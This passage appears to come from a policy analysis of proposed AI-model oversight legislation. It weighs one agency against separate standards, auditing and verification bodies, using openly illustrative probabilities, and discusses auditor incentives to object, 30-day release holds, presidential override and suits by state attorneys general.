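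The combined design would also add hand-offs between the bodies, and these could fail. For instance, the auditor might assume that the standards office knew a test was out of date, while the office waited for auditors to complain. Under either design, someone would have to write a good standard, find the danger and act on it. If a single agency had an independent 80% chance of doing each job properly, it would get all three right 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. If specialized bodies raised that chance to 90% for each job, but each of the two hand-offs failed 5% of the time, the combined design would succeed 0.9³ × 0.95², or 66%, of the time. The specialists would have to do each job properly about 83% of the time to match the single agency. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why dividing the work helps only if each job is done noticeably better.

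Auditors might also become too cautious. Under the July bill, a licensed evaluator could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. The bill would also protect evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An evaluator in doubt would therefore have good reason to object and little to lose. A 30-day hold after every objection would delay many harmless models. The agency could discourage needless objections by publishing how often the second team confirmed each auditor's concerns.

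The agency's head would still answer to the president, who could order the agency to let a hold expire. An earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors offers a partial remedy. It would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner. A state attorney general could then act on the verifier's warning even if the agency ignored it. But any state could also take a developer to court over a release that the federal agency had good reason to allow.
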